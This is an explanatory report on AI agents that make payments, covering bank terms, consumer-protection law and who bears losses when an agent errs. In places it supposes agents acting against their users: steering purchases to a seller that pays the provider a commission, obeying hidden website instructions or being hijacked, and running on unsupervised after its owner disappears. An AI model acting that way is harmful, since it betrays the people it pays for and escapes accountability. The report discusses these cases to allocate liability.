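Critics suspect the banks of protecting their deposits. US checking accounts pay an average of 0.1% interest, and an agent could automatically move idle cash to accounts that pay 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, the customer would earn at least $330 a year instead of $10. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. The economist adds that banks use these cheap deposits to fund lending, so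 losing them would affect lending as well as profits.

Both motives are probably real. The security argument is strongest against agents that use a customer's password, because the bank can't tell them apart from the customer. Chris Ward, who runs enterprise payments at the bank Truist, told the American Banker conference that he had built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that his own bank would notice they weren't him.

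The banks' safety argument gets weaker once an agent identifies itself and has narrow permission. A transfer to the customer's own account at another bank carries less risk of theft than a payment to a stranger, but the customer's current bank loses a deposit. If banks allow identified agents to pay shops but not to move savings to a competitor, the critics will have the better case. JPMorgan is already building its own tool, Smart Cash, for sweeping idle cash. A bank that lets its own agent move money has to explain which of its safety conditions an outside agent couldn't meet.

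### What a signature cannot prove

Suppose the 3 a.m. purchase goes through with every signature valid, but the ticket admits the user only to the online sessions. She had wanted to attend in person and never said so. The agent had drafted the mandate it carried out, so its misunderstanding was already in the text she signed, where "standard ticket" would have looked right to her. Signed proof of intent addresses an agent's errors and hallucinations only if the user spots them in the draft, although AP2's documentation presents it as addressing them directly.

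In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) lists three things a signature can't prove: that the agent interpreted the user's preferences correctly, acted in her interest, and was free of outside incentives. Outside incentives are the hardest for her to discover. If one seller charges $250 and another charges $280 but pays the agent's provider a commission, the agent can choose the second and stay within her $300 limit, and she would see a successful purchase. OpenAI takes no cut of ChatGPT Wallet purchases for now, but Wagman expects some platforms to earn money from merchants and wants enforceable duties to disclose this and to serve the user's interest.

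Wagman would also like mandates to record the user's priorities and when the agent must ask the user first, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". AP2 could support that rule, because developers can define new conditions and a seller's signed order can include its returns policy, so software could compare the two. However, sellers must treat any condition they don't recognise as unmet, so many purchases would fail until most sellers supported the new one. "Get me a good seat" is even harder to support, because nobody has a test for it that the seller, the bank and the user would all accept.

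A provider could at least sign a statement of the commissions it received on each purchase. The statement could still be false, but it would then be evidence against the provider.

### Knowing whose agent it is

Banks must identify their customers under "know your customer" rules, and the payments industry now talks of "know your agent". At the same conference, Meena Athinathan of the consulting firm Cognizant listed four things a bank should confirm: that this is the right human, that the right agent is acting for that human, that the agent has permission, and that the customer meant it to do what it did. A fingerprint check, the agent's key and a signed mandate can confirm the first three reasonably well. No identity check can confirm the fourth, which is the problem of the online-only ticket.

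The rest may not require new technology. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers from companies including OpenAI, Amazon and Okta, proposes applying existing standards such as OAuth and identifying what is missing. Ward points out that corporate treasury systems already give software limited, logged authority to move money.

These checks depend on a person or company being responsible for the agent. But anyone can create an x402 wallet without giving a name, because it needs only a key. For example, a small company's agent might sell market data for stablecoins and use the income to pay for its own computing. If the company closes and nobody turns the agent off, it could go on selling data, some of it wrong, and a customer who relies on that data could lose $5,000. The wallet may contain enough to pay her, but she has nobody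 to claim against, because the wallet can't bear liability under US law (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*, 2026).

Identity checks can still catch such an agent where it depends on ordinary businesses. US exchanges that convert stablecoins into dollars must identify their customers, which may reveal who first funded the wallet or who takes money out of it. The company that rents out the agent's computers knows who opened the account and can turn the computers off. The stablecoin's issuer can freeze the balance, but it needs a reason to examine the wallet. Sellers could also refuse payments from a wallet unless a verified owner has signed for it.

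Requiring a signed owner for every one-cent forecast would cost far more than the forecasts. A threshold would be more practical, such as requiring a signed owner only for wallets that spend more than $1,000 a month. Owners could evade it by splitting their spending among many wallets, so exchanges and wallet services would have to add up the spending from all the wallets that one customer funds. To protect privacy, a wallet service could verify the owner's name and disclose it only when somebody brings a claim.

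An agent's owner should also remain accountable after abandoning it. Whoever last controlled the agent should have to shut it down or transfer it to a named owner who accepts it, and should be responsible for its payments until then. If that person has disappeared, the company hosting the agent should stop it as soon as the company learns that nobody is in charge.

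## Deciding who bears the loss when an agent's payment goes wrong

Even when everyone knows whose agent made a payment, they may disagree about who should bear the loss. Wagman gives the example of a user who asks an agent to plan a family holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that removes the checked bags. The user authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

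Suppose the flights cost $2,200 and the hotel $2,800. She had asked to leave on June 12, but the agent booked June 5, when the family can't travel. Small changes to these facts would change who has to pay.

| Kind of failure | In the holiday example | What the parties would dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | A thief copies the card details and buys $5,000 of electronics | Whether the bank must refund her |
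| Agent exceeded its limit | The agent books a $7,500 holiday | Whether she must pay the extra $2,500 |
| Agent stayed within its limit but misread the request | The agent spends $5,000 on the wrong weekend | Whether anyone else should share the loss |
| Merchant failed to deliver | The hotel gives her room to someone else | Whether the hotel or her card company refunds her |

Payment law was written with thieves and bad merchants in mind and deals with them fairly well, but its drafters did not expect software that has permission to pay and uses it badly. An agent that obeys hidden instructions on a website is harder to classify. The user may feel robbed, but nobody stole her card details, and the payment may have been within her limit. Banks already have a similar problem with customers who are tricked into approving payments themselves. The FBI put US losses from internet crime at more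 than $16.6 billion in 2024, and American Banker notes that much of this came from impersonation and scams of this kind.

### Payments from a bank account

In the US, Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, protects consumers who pay by debit card or most kinds of electronic bank transfer. If someone steals the user's card or login, the user loses at most $50 if she tells her bank within two business days of finding out, and up to $500 if she takes longer. She also has to report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it. If she misses that deadline, there is no cap on later losses that a prompt report would have prevented.

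The bank has the burden of proving that the customer authorised a transfer. The card networks have voluntarily gone further by promising cardholders no liability for unauthorised payments, according to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks.

These protections cover only "unauthorised" transfers. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer makes it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom she gave her card, password or other means of access, until she tells the bank that this person may no longer use the account. The official commentary applies this to a relative or co-worker who spends more than the consumer allowed, so she is fully liable for the excess.

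If the same rule applies to the agent, the user bears the extra $2,500. Suppose that on Friday the agent starts making unwanted payments of $1,000 a day, and she tells her bank on Monday before that day's payment. She bears the $3,000 already paid, and the bank bears any later payments it lets through. Disconnecting the agent in its own app may not shift later losses to the bank, because the rule requires notice to the bank.

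The exclusion does not apply if someone obtained a customer's card or password through fraud or robbery. A customer who gives her password to a criminal's fake agent may therefore be better protected than one who gives it to a reputable company's faulty agent.

The Consumer Bankers Association also lists a benefit to the consumer among the things that restore her protection. Under the regulation, a benefit instead removes that protection, because a transfer that benefits her doesn't count as unauthorised.

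### Whether an agent is a person with access

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. The user could therefore argue that the exclusion for people with access doesn't apply, because she gave her password to a program. But a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer made it. If the agent isn't a person, the transfer may count as her own, as if she had used a faulty budgeting program. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly under a different law when it treated Perplexity's Assistant as the user's tool.

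The bank could argue instead that she gave access to the company that runs the agent, and that the company counts as a person because it is an organisation. The argument is strong when the company stores her password and logs in from its own computers. It is weaker when she runs the agent on her own laptop and no company receives the password, although the payment then looks even more like her own.

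She has a better case if the agent had its own payment token with a $5,000 limit. She never handed over her card or password, and the bank or card network could have refused the $7,500 payment. It would be strange to make her bear the excess when someone else failed to enforce the limit.

If an attacker hijacks the agent, the user can argue that he made the transfer by controlling it, and that he is a person to whom she gave no access. The bank can reply that the instruction came from an agent she had given access. The Consumer Bankers Association treats the law on agents that are compromised or exceed their authority as unsettled. The user's argument seems better, because the exclusion concerns people the consumer chose to trust, and she did not choose the attacker.

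### Credit cards

Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. The card issuer must prove that the use was authorised. However, use counts as unauthorised only if the buyer had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder got no benefit from it. A cardholder can therefore be liable for a purchase she forbade, if something she did led the merchant to reasonably believe that the buyer had authority.

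Courts have applied this rule to people who exceeded a spending limit. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man lent his card to a business associate and, by his account, told him to spend no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. The cardholder had also written to American Express asking it to cap the total at $1,000. An Alabama appeals court still held him responsible because he had voluntarily given the associate the card. A private instruction to an agent resembles the $500 limit, and the decision suggests that even telling the card issuer about a limit may not help.

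In *Citibank v. Gifesman* (2001), a man received $25 a month for letting someone else be a secondary user on his account. A Connecticut court held that he had benefited and so couldn't claim unauthorised use, even if a third person had made the purchases. Banks could try a similar argument against a user whose agent saves her money, though a stranger's purchases with a stolen token would give her no obvious benefit.

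Some card contracts may already cover an agent's purchases without mentioning AI. One Citibank credit card agreement makes a cardholder liable for purchases by anyone she lets use the account, even if she did not intend to be responsible for them. A court would still have to decide whether a program counts as someone she let use the account.

Credit cards protect users better than debit cards when a merchant doesn't deliver. The user can dispute the charge as a billing error by writing to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows it. The issuer then has to investigate and can't collect the disputed amount while it does. Debit card users have no equivalent right under Regulation E and rely mainly on the card network's rules for reversing payments.

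### What the user could recover

| Payment method | Stolen credential | Agent exceeded its limit | Agent misread the request | Merchant failed to deliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debit card | All but $50 or $500 if reported in time, and usually everything under network rules | Probably nothing for payments before she tells the bank | Nothing from the bank | Often a refund under network rules |
| Credit card | All but $50, and usually everything | Probably nothing if the agent had apparent authority | Nothing from the card issuer | A refund through a billing dispute |
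| Bank transfer | Same legal caps as a debit card, except for most wire transfers | Probably nothing for payments before she tells the bank | Nothing from the bank | Only a claim against the merchant |
| Stablecoin | Usually nothing unless someone freezes or returns the money | Usually nothing | Nothing | Only a claim against the merchant |

It isn't clear whether Regulation E covers stablecoins. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed applying it to them in January 2025 but withdrew the proposal that May. The Consumer Bankers Association worries that agents looking for lower prices will move payments to systems with fewer protections. For example, if the hotel takes 2% off for payment in stablecoins, the agent can save $56 on the $2,800 room. But if the hotel then goes out of business, the user may lose everything she paid, which she could probably have recovered if she had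 used a credit card. The discount is worth the risk only if the chance of that loss is below about 2%, and the user should make that choice herself.

No payment method helps with the misread holiday. Wagman notes that OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet preserve the user's ordinary card dispute rights, but those rights don't settle who should pay when the agent's judgement was at fault. The user also can't easily rely on the US rule that lets a customer cancel a mistaken electronic order, because it covers mistakes made by an individual and this one was made by her agent.

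She may get some money back if she acts quickly. For flights booked at least a week before departure, US airlines must either let customers cancel without penalty within 24 hours or hold the fare for that long without payment. If her airline allows cancellation and she notices the wrong date within a day, she can recover the $2,200. Whether she recovers the other $2,800 depends on the hotel's terms. An agent that sends her the full itinerary as soon as it books could therefore save her much of the loss.

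Otherwise, she could bring a claim against the agent's provider for negligence or breach of contract. Participants at a 2025 meeting held by the Consumer Bankers Association doubted that many people would pursue small claims like hers. Legal fees could use up most of the $5,000, and providers' terms usually require private arbitration and bar class actions.

### How Britain and the EU compare

British and EU law treat unauthorised payments similarly because the British rules come from an EU directive. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer can lose up to £35 in Britain or €50 in the EU, but she bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently, or if she deliberately or very carelessly failed to protect her login. Banks could argue that giving a password to an unapproved agent counts as failing to protect it.

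These rules also cover companies that start payments on a customer's behalf, which must have a licence. If a payment made this way was unauthorised, the customer's bank refunds her first and can then recover the money from the company if the company was at fault. This would be a good model for AI agents, because the customer wouldn't have to work out whether her bank or the agent's provider had made the mistake. The model depends on the provider having a licence and enough money to repay the bank.

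Since October 2024, British banks have also had to reimburse most consumers whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. The scheme is designed for cases where the fraudster deceives the customer, so it's unclear how it would apply if the fraudster deceived only the customer's agent. It does not cover an ordinary dispute with a genuine merchant.

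Section 75 of Britain's Consumer Credit Act makes a credit card company liable alongside the merchant for a breach of contract or a false statement, if the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. The user could claim if the hotel gave away her room, or if the airline's agent falsely promised that the fare included bags. But the protection can fail when a middleman takes the payment, so she might lose it if an agent platform collects the money and then pays the hotel.

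None of these rules covers the misread holiday either. The usual 14-day right to cancel an online purchase doesn't help, because it excludes flights and hotel stays on fixed dates.

### The terms banks adopted in autumn 2026

In November 2026, Citi (2026) added a section to its online agreement that cautions customers against using third-party AI agents. If a customer gives an agent her login anyway, Citi treats whatever the agent does as authorised, including when it misreads an instruction or exceeds its authority. If the agent shares or leaks her login, Citi also treats whatever anyone else does with it as authorised. She is responsible for monitoring the agent, and Citi disclaims any duty to investigate whether the agent followed her instructions. The section doesn't apply to agents that Citi provides.

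Under terms that took effect on November 24, Wells Fargo may treat requests from a third-party AI tool as if they came from the customer, according to the bank's summary of the changes, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*. Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, quotes stronger wording from the agreement itself, under which the customer uses an agent "AT YOUR OWN RISK". PNC and Citizens also changed their terms, according to *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), an article on the Korean news site Wikitree.

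Citizens Bank had a similar rule before agents became an issue. A March 2026 version of its *Citizens Digital Terms and Conditions* makes a customer who shares her login responsible for payments by the person she shared it with, "even if that third-party exceeds your authorization". Newer terms at other banks mostly extend this rule from people to software.

Truist's terms follow Regulation E more closely. From January 14, 2027, the bank may treat an agent's instructions as authorised until the customer changes her login or tells the bank to stop accepting them, "subject to applicable law". Truist's *Service agreement updates to Online and Mobile Banking* adds that customers may connect agents only through a method the bank has approved, and it has not yet approved any agent or third-party AI platform.

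Under the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a consumer can't sign away her rights by contract, so these terms can't override the law. They add little if the law already makes her pay when her agent exceeds its authority, and the bank can't use them to make her pay if it doesn't. Citi's terms partly reflect this with an exception for "applicable law", but the exception appears only in the sentence on an agent's own errors, not the one on leaked logins.

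The rule on leaked logins is the hardest to defend. The customer gave her login to the agent, but she never authorised the thief who obtained it from the agent. Regulation E's commentary also prevents a bank from increasing a consumer's liability for carelessness, such as writing her PIN on her card. Citi's refusal to investigate is also hard to defend, because a bank must investigate when a consumer reports an unauthorised transfer.

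The terms could still have a large effect. A customer who reads that every payment is her responsibility may never make a claim. Regulation E also doesn't protect business accounts, so a small company may have little defence against terms like these.

Banks reasonably object, though, that if they always had to refund the customer, they would be insuring the mistakes of software they didn't choose and couldn't inspect. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that when an agent logs in with a customer's password, the bank may see what the agent spent but not what the customer allowed. Albu reports that Bank of America is working with agents' providers to make sure customers can trace money that an agent has moved, which would at least give everyone better evidence. The objection is less persuasive from banks that want customers to use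 the banks' own agents. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, notes that several large US banks tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants.

In December 2026, California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who gave AI agents access to their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reported that lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to lawsuits.

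Companies can promise customers more than the law requires. Robinhood puts the risk of an agent's orders on the user, while American Express offers cardholders protection for purchases made by agents. Robinhood's rule is easier to accept because the user decides how much to put in the agent's separate account. A card with a $20,000 credit limit exposes the user to a much larger loss. The value of purchase protection depends especially on whether it covers only certain agents, and whether it covers an agent's misreading of the user's instructions or only payments above the user's limit.

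### Who should bear the loss

Wagman lists five parties that could bear the loss when an agent misreads a user's holiday request, and no current rule determines which of them does. The loss could fall on the user if her request was vague, on the agent's provider if its model misunderstood her, or on the airline if its agent persuaded the user's agent to accept a worse deal. It could also fall on the platform that decided which options to show first, or on the company that processed the payment.

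Making the user pay is simple and gives her a reason to write clear instructions. If she had asked for "a weekend in early June", she could hardly blame the agent for choosing June 5. But if she had written "June 12" and the agent still chose June 5, a clearer instruction would not have helped. She also can't easily choose a more reliable agent, because providers may not publish their error rates. In Anthropic's market experiment, people with the weaker agent didn't notice they were getting worse deals.

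An enforcement attorney from New York, speaking on the panel covered by PYMNTS, said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The provider can fix the model for all its users at once, and it has the record of what the user asked for. The main objection is that a provider that paid for every disappointment would attract false claims, such as a user who regretted a trip saying she had wanted a different weekend. The provider should therefore pay when the record shows that a booking contradicted the request, and the user should bear the loss when her words reasonably allowed it.

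The legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered a more general test in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which places a loss on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose agents misread 1% of holiday requests and each mistake costs $2,000 after refunds. The expected loss is then $20 per booking. The costs and success rates in this table are also invented.

| Who takes the precaution | Precaution | Cost per booking | Errors prevented | Expected saving after cost |
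|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Reads the full itinerary | $2.00 of her time | 70% | $12.00 |
| Agent's provider | Compares the booking with the request and asks if unsure | $0.50 | 80% | $15.50 |
| Airline | Asks the agent to confirm the date | $0.10 | 10% | $1.90 |
| Bank | Phones the user about the payment | $4.00 | 10% | −$2.00 |

On these figures, the provider should bear the loss. The bank's call achieves little because the bank sees an expected payment to an airline and doesn't know the right date. The provider's check still leaves an expected loss of $4 per booking. If the user's reading would also catch 70% of the remaining errors, it would save another $2.80 for $2 of her time, but she would have no reason to look if the provider paid for everything.

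A better rule would depend on what each side did. The provider would pay for a misreading unless it had shown the user the dates, refund terms and baggage allowance on one clear screen and she had approved them. If she had let the agent book without asking, the provider would still pay if the agent contradicted a clear instruction. The airline would pay if its agent had hidden the loss of the bags. This fits the principle that responsibility should follow authority, because the user answers for what she approved and the provider for how its agent used the freedom she gave it.

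For other failures, a different party may be able to prevent the loss at the lowest cost. A bank or wallet service can enforce a spending limit at almost no cost, so it should pay if it accepted the limit and let a larger payment through. When a thief uses a leaked token, the company that leaked it should eventually pay, but the bank is better placed to refund the user first.

A shared fund could pay when nobody can establish the cause. It would spread across many bookings a $5,000 loss that might ruin one family's holiday. Suppose two providers handle the same number of bookings, but one misreads 0.2% of requests and the other 1.8%. At $2,000 per mistake, their expected losses are $4 and $36 per booking. A fund that charged both $20 would make the careful provider cover part of the careless one's losses and give neither much reason to improve. Charges based on each provider's record would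 work better, though a new provider would have no record. Wagman argues that clear rules on who bears each risk would also allow insurers to price those risks.

### Lessons from chip cards

Wagman cites as a precedent the change in liability that helped introduce chip cards. In the US, the bank that issued a card used to bear most losses when criminals used a counterfeit copy in a shop. From October 2015, the card networks moved the loss to the shop's side if the real card had a chip and the shop's terminal couldn't read it. If a criminal bought an $800 television with a counterfeit card, a shop with an old terminal could lose the $800, while a shop with a chip reader would normally be protected.

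Visa reported that by March 2019, counterfeit fraud had fallen by 87% at US shops that had upgraded to accept chip cards. But criminals also moved to remote payments, where the chip made no difference. The Federal Reserve estimated that fraud on cards used in person fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while fraud on cards used remotely rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Online fraud might have grown anyway, but the figures suggest that a rule for one kind of failure can fail to reduce total losses.

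The precedent fits stolen credentials and broken spending limits well. Whether a wallet checked a signed limit is a factual question, like whether a terminal could read a chip. A card network could make whoever skipped the check bear the loss. To apply this rule to AI providers, the network would need them to accept its rules, perhaps as a condition of receiving payment tokens.

Misread requests fit the rule less well, because no device can show that an agent understood what someone wanted. The rule could instead depend on something a provider can prove, such as whether it showed the user the dates before paying. This would reward a useful precaution, and no one would have to judge how well the model understood the request. But it would encourage providers to add approval screens that users stop reading, so the rule should cover only the few terms that can make a purchase useless if they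 are wrong.

The industry may not write such rules on its own. The Consumer Bankers Association suggests private network rules that would also bind developers and merchants, and says new legislation may be unnecessary. Wagman doubts that private standards can settle liability, because every company involved would prefer someone else to bear the loss. The chip rules had an advantage because card networks already had authority over both banks and shops. Those rules also divided losses between businesses and left the cardholder's legal protection in place. The banks' new terms for agents move losses onto the customer, who takes no part in the companies' negotiations over liability.

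British banks often refused to refund disputed chip-card payments on the grounds that their records showed the correct PIN. *Chip and PIN is Broken* (Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues, 2010) showed that a criminal could use a stolen card without knowing its PIN while the terminal recorded that the PIN had been verified. A bank could likewise rely on an agent's signed mandate to refuse a refund, even if a software flaw had produced the signature. The bank and the agent's provider should therefore have to show that their systems worked properly, because the user can't inspect them.
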